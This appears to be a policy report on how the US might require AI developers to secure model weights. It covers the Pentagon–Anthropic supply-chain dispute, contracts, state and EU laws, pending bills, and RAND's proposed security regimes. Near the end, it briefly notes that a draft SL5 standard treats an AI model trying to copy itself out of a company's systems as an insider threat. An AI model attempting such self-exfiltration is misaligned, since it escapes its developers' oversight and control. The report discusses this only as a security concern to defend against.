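The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute's origins. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. DoD had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 GSA and DoD authorized Claude at FedRAMP High.

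In fall 2025, DoD asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on DoD's use of the model and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Hegseth said that if it refused, DoD would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

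Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as DoD. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. In early March, he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and DoD ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

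DoD argued that it could not depend on a supplier that claimed a say over military operations. It warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter a model during combat. Government lawyers later backed away from the idea that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, but maintained that the company could secretly change a model's behavior before delivery to reflect its own moral and policy views. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends DoD on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

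Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. It had offered to help DoD move to another supplier. It also submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once DoD had deployed it. In its view, the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

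The courts have split. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, finding that DoD was free to choose another vendor but that the wider measures were unlawful retaliation. She pointed out that DoD had kept negotiating after the designation and that one official had written, "I think we are very close here". The government had also continued to discuss using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

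The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the other law on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority accepted DoD's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

| Government measure | Latest ruling | Position in November 2026 |
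|---|---|---|
| Designation under the defense procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Judge Lin struck it down | Anthropic's win stands apart from the Washington case |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it | Anthropic is seeking a rehearing |
| Government-wide ban, and the order to military contractors | Judge Lin blocked both | DoD can still choose other suppliers |

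On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018.

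### What purchasing power can and cannot do

The dispute between DoD and Anthropic was about permitted uses, not security, but it tested the same kind of leverage that a security clause would rely on. DoD could replace Anthropic with companies that accepted its terms, but could not make Anthropic accept them, even though refusal put an agreement worth up to $200 million at risk.

The threat to Anthropic's other business was much more serious. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. Anthropic told the court that the full restrictions could cut its revenue from defense contractors and other DoD-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars. This is the company's own estimate, made in a lawsuit where a large loss helped its case. Still, it suggests that the government's main leverage over a big developer is its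 influence on other buyers. Judge Lin found that DoD had no authority to forbid contractors from all business with Anthropic.

The government was also less free to drop Anthropic than its statements implied. In his order, Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. By April, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, according to news reports cited in Judge Lin's order. An agency that badly wants a developer's next model will find it hard to refuse that model over a security weakness.

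Excluding a developer would also defeat the purpose of a rule on weight security, because the developer would keep its weights but might no longer have a contractual duty to protect them.

The dispute may also have made developers warier of government contracts. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes Anthropic's argument that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If other developers share that fear, some may keep their government business small enough to give up, which would weaken security clauses too.

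### The case for using contracts anyway

Contracts are still the government's quickest way to set security requirements for AI developers. Congress has already passed Section 1513, and DoD has contracting officers, standard clauses and inspectors. If DoD used GSA's method, it could have a clause in new contracts within a year. A general statute would require Congress to agree on who should regulate AI developers and how, which could take years.

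A contract also burdens only the companies that choose to sign it. A start-up with no interest in defense work would pay nothing, and a supplier that found the terms too costly could stop selling to the government. This makes a procurement rule easier to defend politically and in court than a rule for the whole industry.

Crowell suggests that the framework may help set de facto standards for the market beyond DoD. This is plausible if developers use one secure research environment for all their models instead of building a second one for DoD. It is less likely if the clause lets them protect only a separate government copy.

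Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) lists Section 1513 among the provisions with high potential to speed up AI security. Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, argues that the section's standards could improve DoD's defenses against insiders and outsiders. Any benefit depends on DoD finishing the framework, for which Congress set no deadline.

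### Where contracts fall short

Developers can choose whether to accept procurement contracts, which is also the main weakness of using them to impose security requirements. A developer with large commercial sales can decline, and one that never sought government work is not covered.

Purchasing officials also have mixed motives. DoD wants powerful models quickly, and Congress has told it to count delay as a drawback of security requirements. Lawfare notes that Hegseth has made secure use part of DoD's definition of responsible AI, so the department has some interest in security. But officials who need a model for an urgent operation will be tempted to waive a security requirement or accept a developer's promise to meet it later.

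A contractual duty can also disappear quickly. DoD suspended CMMC's audits by memorandum, and GSA can withdraw its AI clause without an act of Congress. Developers therefore have less reason to redesign a data center to meet a rule that may be gone before construction is finished.

Careful drafting could fix part of this. A clause could cover every copy of a model and the more advanced models still in training, rather than only the version DoD buys. It could also require the developer to keep protecting the weights for several years after the contract ends, so that neither side could end the duty by leaving the contract. Mitch and colleagues' proposal for a federal-use authorization also relies on the government's power as a customer. But the more of a developer's own research a clause covers, the more it costs the developer to accept, and for the largest developers DoD's payments cover very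 little of that cost.

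## Statutes and voluntary commitments as the legal basis

A developer can avoid a contract's security requirements by declining the contract, but it cannot opt out of a statute, and several statutes already cover the security of model weights. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state and international rules for frontier AI and found that nearly all of them require security measures, such as protecting weights from unauthorized access. But they impose two different duties. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to be secure, while California and New York require it to publish and follow a security policy that it largely writes itself.

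| Law | Duty on weight security | Maximum penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Secure the model and its physical infrastructure | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework that covers the security of weights, and comply with it | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
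| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

### The EU's duty to be secure

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. If it doesn't, the European Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its yearly turnover, or about 11 days of revenue. Under DORA, by contrast, a supplier risks a fine only for failing to cooperate.

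Deciding what "adequate" means is difficult. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The first two correspond roughly to RAND's SL3. The code does not say that a developer must plan for a foreign intelligence service, but a company with one of the world's most capable models would struggle to argue that it does not expect such an attacker.

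The chapter also lists measures, including a register of every device and location that stores the weights, and encryption of the weights in storage and in transit. A signatory can substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. It must protect the weights until it publishes them or securely deletes them, including copies in training and research systems, which CMMC and FedRAMP mostly miss. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

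Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company that does not sign still has the duty under Article 55 but must show another way that its security is adequate.

The Act has two larger gaps. First, its duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research. Second, the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, which would protect European users from a dangerous product but would not make the weights on the developer's servers any more secure.

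### California and New York: keeping your own promises

SB 53's main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". Among other things, the framework must describe the company's cybersecurity practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

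If a developer's framework promises that two people will approve every copy of the weights, and researchers then copy the weights freely, the developer has violated SB 53. California's attorney general can sue without showing that the developer sold anything to a government or that a theft occurred, so the law covers some broken promises that the False Claims Act can't. But like that act, it is weak against vague promises, because it sets no minimum standard for the security itself.

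The penalties are small for companies of this size. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue in less than eight minutes. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force the company to disclose documents, and both would probably worry it more than the fine.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Unauthorized access to weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A spy who copied a model would usually cause no injury traceable to the theft, so developers need not report the most important kind of theft.

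New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's approach, with higher penalties for repeat violations and a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois legislators passed a bill in 2026 that requires independent audits. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, identifies this requirement as the main difference from the other state laws. An auditor could discover that a developer had ignored its own framework even if no whistleblower came forward.

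These laws are new, and their effect depends largely on how officials apply them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats California's implementation as unfinished and predicts that the state's choices will influence rules elsewhere. A state could make its existing law more effective by asking developers for specific, testable descriptions of their security, though publishing all the details would help attackers.

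### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on frontier AI with President Trump on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although their clouds host other developers' models.

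The Accord originally had no dates. The administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on some in early December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
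| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

None of these commitments mentions model weights, theft or foreign spies. A company could count its limits on copying weights among its "technical safety controls" and ask the auditor to test them, or it could confine the audit to how its models behave. Either choice would meet the deadline, so the Accord's audits will cover weight security only if a company chooses to include it. Stan also points out that the auditors have no set date by which they must finish.

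The published dates also come with no test of who is qualified to audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair. CMMC and FedRAMP both accredit their assessors but still had trouble with firms that depend on fees from the companies they assess.

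In 2023, leading AI companies voluntarily promised the Biden administration that they would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased model weights. Fifteen companies had joined by the end of that year, and Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). An October 2023 executive order built on those promises and told the government to collect information on how developers protected their weights. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* now lists it as defunct. The dated commitments of 2026 are less specific about weights than the 2023 promises were.

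The administration has sent mixed signals about whether it will regulate AI companies. The vice president praised its preference for working with them instead of regulating them, according to Robles's (2026) report from the signing, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering whether to make the Accord binding.

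A voluntary commitment can still have legal consequences. A company that falsely tells the public it has an independent auditor checking its security may face a claim that it misled customers or investors. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale, a law firm that advises AI companies, tells them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. This advice could make commitments more honest but also vaguer.

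### Three bills in Congress

Congress had three main frontier AI bills before it in early December, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. None is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would let the government block dangerous models and that none would override stronger state laws. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

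**FRONTIER Act.** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original bill, which went to committee in July and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since released a revised bill without Obernolte's formal support. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), follows California's structure by requiring a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". "Nonpublic" is clearer than California's "unreleased" because it plainly includes a model that customers can use but not download.

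The July bill improves on California's law in three other ways:

- Any unauthorized access to weights, or theft of them, counts as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt.
- A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days, and would review them every year.
- An outside auditor would check each year whether the developer was following its framework.

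The developer would choose and pay the auditor, as CMMC contractors do, although neither could have a financial interest in the other. The auditor would also assess the developer against the developer's own framework, so the audit's value for weight security would depend on how demanding the under secretary's minimum was.

The largest developers would face a stricter test, in which specially licensed organizations would judge whether the framework was adequate to control catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk covers risk from how a developer stores a model, so an assessor could probably object to weak protection against theft. But the definition counts only harm from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A rival government might use stolen weights to catch up in military technology without ever causing such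 an incident, so the definition leaves out one of the main national-security reasons for protecting weights.

The thresholds also leave gaps. To count as large, a developer must have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million, so a well-funded laboratory with a dangerous model but nothing for sale would not be covered. As training methods improve, a developer may need fewer than 10²⁶ operations to build a model worth stealing, but the under secretary could only raise the thresholds, not lower them to cover such models.

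**MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff introduced this bill on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In their comparison, Hashim and colleagues do not mention a separate duty to secure weights. A regulator could in principle make good security a condition of approval, which would be a powerful incentive because a developer earns nothing from a model it can't release. But the weights are already worth stealing by the time the developer applies, so it would be better to require a license earlier, to train the model or store its weights.

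Representatives Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and later a discussion draft. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) covers safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers, but does not mention model weights. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally, and would require models to meet government standards.

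Of the three bills, this one would probably give a regulator the best opportunity to address weight security, because its evaluators would be on site before release. Whether they examined security would depend on the standards the Commerce Department wrote. The evaluations would also give more people some access to the models, so evaluators should work through an interface that cannot return the weights. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

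Getting any bill through Congress is slow. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats won both houses in November, which improves the prospects for legislation, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

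### What happened when electricity rules became law

Congress made the power industry's voluntary reliability rules enforceable in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The act let a federal commission certify an expert body to draft the technical rules, and the commission chose the industry's existing reliability organization, now called NERC. The commission can approve a standard or send it back, but it can't write its own. Once approved, a standard binds every company that uses, owns or operates the main transmission grid.

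The act allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In 2019, NERC imposed a $10 million penalty on one company for 127 violations of its security standards. Under the voluntary system, the same failures might have embarrassed the company but would not have led to a fine.

Congress added the power to enforce after the industry had already written rules, trained people to apply them and learned which ones companies ignored. AI companies' frameworks and the Accord's internal standards could serve as a similar first draft, provided someone records them in enough detail for a regulator to adopt.

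Mandatory standards were slow to arrive, however. Congress passed the act forty years after the 1965 blackout, and it took the 2003 blackout to make it do so. The federal commission did not approve a full set of mandatory cybersecurity standards until January 2008. A theft of model weights may cause nothing as visible as a blackout, so legislators who wait for a clear disaster could act long after the theft.

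### What happened when the chemical program expired

The federal program for chemical plants resembled a rule for model weights more closely than CMMC does, because it covered sites based on what they held, not whom they sold to. A company with more than a set amount of a dangerous chemical had to tell the government. If officials judged the site high-risk, the company had to write a security plan, and inspectors checked that the company followed it.

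Congress created the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards program in 2006 as a temporary measure and kept extending it. In July 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension, but a single senator blocked a quick vote, and the program's authority expired on July 28. The chemicals were still as dangerous, but the government could no longer inspect sites, make them keep their security plans, or require them to have workers checked against the terrorist watch list.

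Statutes are therefore less durable than they look. The program lapsed because its statute expired by default, even though nearly every member of the House wanted to keep it. A law on securing model weights could instead stay in force until repealed and require Congress or the regulator to review it every few years. Congress would face somewhat less pressure to correct mistakes, but protection against spies would not end because of a missed renewal deadline.

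Losing the watch-list checks would be especially serious for AI developers, who would depend on similar help to vet staff with access to weights. A plant can keep its fence and guards without a statute, but it cannot search the government's intelligence files itself.

### Contract, statute or promise

The table compares the three legal bases. Section 1513's terms for DoD's AI suppliers belong in the first column.

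| | Contract | Statute | Voluntary commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Suppliers, and subcontractors if the clause reaches them | Every company that fits the definition | Companies that sign |
| Speed | From seven months for GSA's AI clause to nearly six years for CMMC | Often years to pass, then months or years to take effect | Weeks or months |
| Strength | Loss of business, and fraud claims for false statements | Fines and orders, as strong as legislators make them | Mostly reputation |
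| Durability | Ends with the contract, or when an agency drops the clause | Lasts until repeal or an expiry date | Lasts while the company finds it worthwhile |
| Ease of updating | Fairly easy for new contracts, harder for old ones | Hard, unless a regulator can change the technical rules | Very easy, including to weaken it |
| A firm's ability to leave | Decline the next contract | Stay below the threshold or leave the market | Withdraw at any time |

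The best case for **voluntary commitments** is that they are fast and flexible. Six companies accepted deadlines only a month or two away while bills were pending in Congress. Nobody has yet built an SL5 facility, so a detailed law written now might lock in the wrong controls, whereas companies can try different ones and drop those that fail. Voluntary commitments are the best choice if theft mainly endangers the developers themselves, because self-interest will then make them keep their word. This approach also depends on every important developer signing. A coalition of advocacy groups led by ARI (2026) disputes both points, telling Senate leaders that companies have not been open about incidents and that voluntary agreements cover only what the companies allow. The coalition's evidence concerns AI safety more than theft, but companies have a similar incentive to hide failures in both areas.

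Contracts are strongest where the government is a customer the developer wants to keep. Officials can write demanding terms for the few suppliers that matter, pay part of the cost of compliance, and test the rules before anyone applies them to a whole industry. Contracts are the best legal basis if the worst risks come from models the government uses, or if every company with dangerous model weights also wants government work. The second condition holds for most leading American developers today. It may fail for a new laboratory with private money, and DoD's dispute with Anthropic showed how quickly a supplier can end up outside the system.

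The case for a statute is strongest when the harm falls on people outside the company and one careless developer is enough to cause it. If five out of six companies protect their model weights well, only a statute can require the sixth to do the same. A statute can also keep companies that spend little on security from undercutting rivals that spend heavily. But a badly written law burdens everyone and is slow to fix, so choosing a statute assumes that the danger is serious enough to justify that risk and that there is time for the law to take effect. A bill passed in mid-2027 with an 18-month delay would not take full effect until the end of 2028.

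If the danger is serious and near, a statute would be the right instrument but would come late. The government could meanwhile require model weight security in its contracts and ask the Accord's signatories to add it to their audits. If both used the same definitions and measurements, Congress could later make them compulsory without starting again, much as it did with the electricity rules.

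## Proposed security regimes for AI developers, and how one would run

Whatever its legal basis, a security regime needs someone to write the requirements, check that developers meet them and act when they don't. The 2025 RAND study by Mitch and colleagues is probably the most detailed public attempt to design a regime that does all three for AI.

### RAND's evidence and its four elements

Mitch and colleagues drew on case studies of American regimes, a literature review, and 17 interviews with people in government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They report seven case studies, but one table lists eight. The difference is probably FedRAMP, which is in that table but not in the later side-by-side comparison. The interviews provide limited evidence about AI companies because few interviewees worked at an AI lab at the time. Some federal experts were also reluctant to talk during the change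 of administration in early 2025.

The study found four elements in every regime it compared, and more gaps in security where one of them was weak.

- **Institutional capacity** means the authority, money and expertise to run the regime. The health department lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose substantially.
- **Security requirements** tell firms what to protect and how well. Officials left the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unrevised for more than a decade, and some plants found it no longer relevant.
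- **Compliance verification** shows whether firms do what they promised. An inspector general found in 2024 that the health department's audits were too narrow to judge how well firms protected electronic records.
- **Enforcement** gives firms a reason to comply. Regulators mostly asked for a repair plan and saved penalties for serious or repeated violations.

CMMC is a recent example of a regime with one element missing. In July 2026, DoD suspended most of the verification, though the 110 requirements and the liability for false scores remain.

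### Three designs and a voluntary alternative

RAND's strictest design, SAFE-AI, would need an act of Congress. The act would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models by agreement with their developers, into a regulator with a five-member board. Developers would report how much computation they used in training, and the regulator would sort them into tiers using thresholds that RAND offers as an illustration.

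| Training operations | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ | Defend against state attackers, and accept regular audits and government penetration tests |
| 10²³ to 10²⁶ | Meet baseline controls, write a security plan and undergo a yearly audit |
| Fewer than 10²³ | Register the model, meet baseline controls and certify its own compliance |

Developers would report significant incidents within 72 hours. A developer that failed an inspection might get 30 days to fix a critical failure and 90 days to fix a moderate one, and could be fined if it missed the deadline. The example fines range from $100,000 for a problem such as a late report to $10 million plus $5 million a day for a systemic failure, and might be capped at 2 percent of yearly revenue. Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter pace, so its cap would be about $1.4 billion,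 which the daily fine would take about nine months to reach. The regulator could also halt training, which would probably worry a developer more than the fines.

SecureAI relies on the government's purchasing power. The White House budget office would issue a policy, officials would add a clause to federal purchasing rules, and a new AI office inside FedRAMP would authorize developers whose models agencies use. The requirements would also cover the environment where a developer builds its model, which FedRAMP mostly leaves out today. The developer would choose an accredited assessor, and the authorization might last two years.

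SecureAI's levels depend on the sensitivity of the agency's data. The lowest corresponds to SL1 through SL3, the middle to SL4, and the highest, for Secret and Top Secret data, to SL5. As written, SecureAI is stricter than SAFE-AI, whose standards aim at roughly SL3 and SL4. But officials would almost certainly waive the highest level for the eight companies that already have agreements to put their AI on classified networks, since none appears to have reached it.

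The third design is an industry body, the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization (FASSO). Developers would join voluntarily but would then have to follow its rules. Its committees would set standards, accredit auditors and settle disputes, and it would publish which models it had certified. Its strongest sanctions would be withdrawing a certificate and publicizing the reason. A developer with plenty of customers might accept both sanctions rather than slow its research.

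RAND's fourth option has no compulsory standards. Instead, the government would help developers write technical standards, share intelligence about attackers, test their defenses and vet their staff. There are gaps for new standards to fill. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's SL2 to SL4 lists with existing standards and found no explicit standard for several important ones, including limits on output and monitoring of how people use the weights.

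Some cooperation of this kind has begun, but it consists of tests of what a model can do, which give the government little information about who could steal it. CAISI has completed more than 40 model assessments, and every major American frontier developer now takes part in its voluntary tests before release, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* adds that officials do not block releases.

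RAND rated all four options on the same three questions.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Keeps industry's burden low |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | High | High | Low |
| SecureAI | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| FASSO | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are informed judgments, and they are not entirely consistent. The summary gives FASSO the best mark for low burden, but a later table lists its burden as moderate. SecureAI gets only "medium" for security, despite its SL5 tier, largely because joining would be voluntary. Ranking SAFE-AI above the others is still convincing, because it is the only option that would cover a careless developer that didn't want to join.

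### Where compute thresholds fall short

Computation is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But a model's value to a thief depends on what it can do, and better training methods can produce the same capabilities with less computation. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, after three years a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with an eighth of the computation, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. The new model would be just as dangerous if stolen, but SAFE-AI would put it in the middle tier, which doesn't require developers to defend against states.

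The lowest tier has the opposite problem because it has no minimum threshold, which a real law would have to set. Read literally, it would require a student who trained a small general-purpose model to register it and meet baseline controls, which RAND suggests setting at about SL3. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), no AI company met SL3 in July 2025.

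A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that regulators are unlikely to be able to keep such triggers up to date, and proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, much as American law regulates insurers and financial firms. This approach suits security well because one company's models usually share staff, buildings and login systems. But on its own it could miss a small laboratory with a dangerous model, or a contractor holding a copy of another company's model.

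The government has since tried a trigger based on capability. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a review that reportedly covers proprietary models with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities and excludes open ones. The article questions that exclusion because an open model can be just as dangerous. The exclusion makes sense for a rule against theft, however, because anyone can already download an open model's weights. A capability test also has to wait until the model exists, so a regulator would still want a trigger based on computation as an early warning.

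### Other proposals from 2025 and 2026

The other proposals disagree mainly about how much to compel. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* favors first requiring companies to tell the government how they protect their weights and to give notice of large training runs, then making the rules stricter as models improve. Under this proposal, the government would halt a run that broke set standards, such as the duty to give notice. The reporting requirements would be quick to start, but reporting weak security does not by itself fix it.

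*AI Integrity* (2026) instead recommends voluntary NIST standards that agencies could use as benchmarks when they buy AI. The standards would cover secret changes to a model as well as theft, and companies could choose protections based on their own risk. That flexibility is a poor fit for protecting model weights, because most of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company. NIST has also made slow progress on its AI overlays, which is another reason not to rely on these standards alone.

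Proposals also differ on who should check developers' security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outside auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information, who would test a company's systems and its security claims. Such access would be much better than reading policies, but it would make each auditor another target for spies. If developers paid the auditors, the regime would also have the same conflict of interest as CMMC and FedRAMP.

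Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal to avoid that conflict by having federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models while agencies make the final decision. The centers do not depend on developers for money because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. The proposal concerns which models count as frontier AI, but the same centers could assess weight security. The proposal acknowledges that an extra assessor takes time and resources.

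Nevo focuses on building defenses that a regulator could later require. The government would test small secure facilities that run models, then build full SL5 data centers for tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the data centers, and public-private partnerships would run them, much as they run the Energy Department's national laboratories. Developers would not have to use the new defenses immediately, so the program need not slow AI research. But the defenses would protect nothing until someone decided to switch them on, which could happen too late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the default path, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

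### What the regime for classified contractors adds

CMMC and FedRAMP mostly examine systems. The National Industrial Security Program, which governs companies that handle classified information, also examines the company, its owners and its people. A 1993 executive order established the program, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) administers.

A company needs a **facility clearance**, the government's decision that it can be trusted with secrets. An agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company, and its senior managers need clearances of their own. If the company breaks the rules, the government can end the clearance and with it the company's classified work. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months of vetting, so a regime for securing model weights would have to impose its basic duties before a developer is cleared.

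The **foreign-ownership review** determines whether a foreign investor, lender or director could influence the company. A small stake might require only a board resolution that denies the investor access to secrets. If a foreign owner has control, US citizens with security clearances may have to run the business in its place. AI developers raise very large sums, and an investor with a board seat could ask for technical details or press for a data center in a particular country. RAND lists investor vetting among the measures that have no explicit standard, so this review would fill a gap.

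**Personnel vetting** begins with a background investigation. DCSA then keeps checking cleared people against criminal, financial and terrorism databases, whereas a single check can satisfy CMMC. An employee who deliberately mishandles classified information can go to prison.

With rare exceptions, only US citizens can get a clearance. Mitch and colleagues warn that this could shut out foreign-born researchers, whom AI companies rely on heavily. Suppose a developer has 500 researchers, 200 of them foreign nationals. RAND's suggested limits on access to weights would allow 170 people to work with the weights in some form. If foreign nationals made up the same share of that group, a citizenship rule would displace 68 people. If a researcher costs $1 million a year and displacement halves each one's output, the loss is $34 million a year. Applying the rule to all 500 researchers would raise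 the loss to $100 million a year.

Some of those people would leave, perhaps for a competitor abroad, and take know-how that no access rule can recover. That may be a bigger loss than the money. The rule would also not stop a citizen who took a bribe.

RAND suggests a tailored investigation without a formal clearance. The government would check people for ties to foreign intelligence services and tell the developer what it found, and the developer would decide whom to trust. The investigation could cover foreign nationals, but DCSA would need new legal authority to run it and already has a backlog. A quicker check against government databases would help less, because a spy with a clean record would pass. Still, a similar program for chemical plants identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

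The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* contains a private substitute for government personnel screening, with five levels of trust. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the government's, and people at the top two levels and their references are also interviewed. Staff at the third level and above report foreign contacts. Companies repeat the screening every 13 months for people at the top level. That is less often than the six months in RAND's SL3 list, but the draft adds intensive monitoring between screenings. The draft also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems as a kind of insider, but it leaves specific defenses against that to a later version.

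### One developer under a combined regime

Suppose Congress has given a regulator the powers it needs, and a developer plans to train a new model in June. The developer owns one training cluster, rents computing capacity from two cloud providers, and sells to businesses and government agencies. The table shows where each part of the developer's regulatory treatment comes from.

| Step | Borrowed from | Known weakness | Does it transfer? |
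|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | DORA's designation of critical suppliers, and the chemical program's duty to report | DORA counts customers, and its first list took ten months | With changes: keep the procedure and replace the criteria |
| Scope | CMMC's asset categories | They follow government data | With changes: put weights in place of CUI |
| Controls | FedRAMP High | Loose wording, and no named attacker | With changes: add numbers and RAND's measures |
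| People | The classified-contractor program | Citizenship rule and long waits | Vetting and ownership review do; the citizenship rule does not |
| Testing | DORA's simulated attacks, and CMMC Level 3's government assessors | Three years between tests | Well |
| Evidence | FedRAMP 20x | Firms choose their own measurements | Well for settings, poorly for insiders and buildings |
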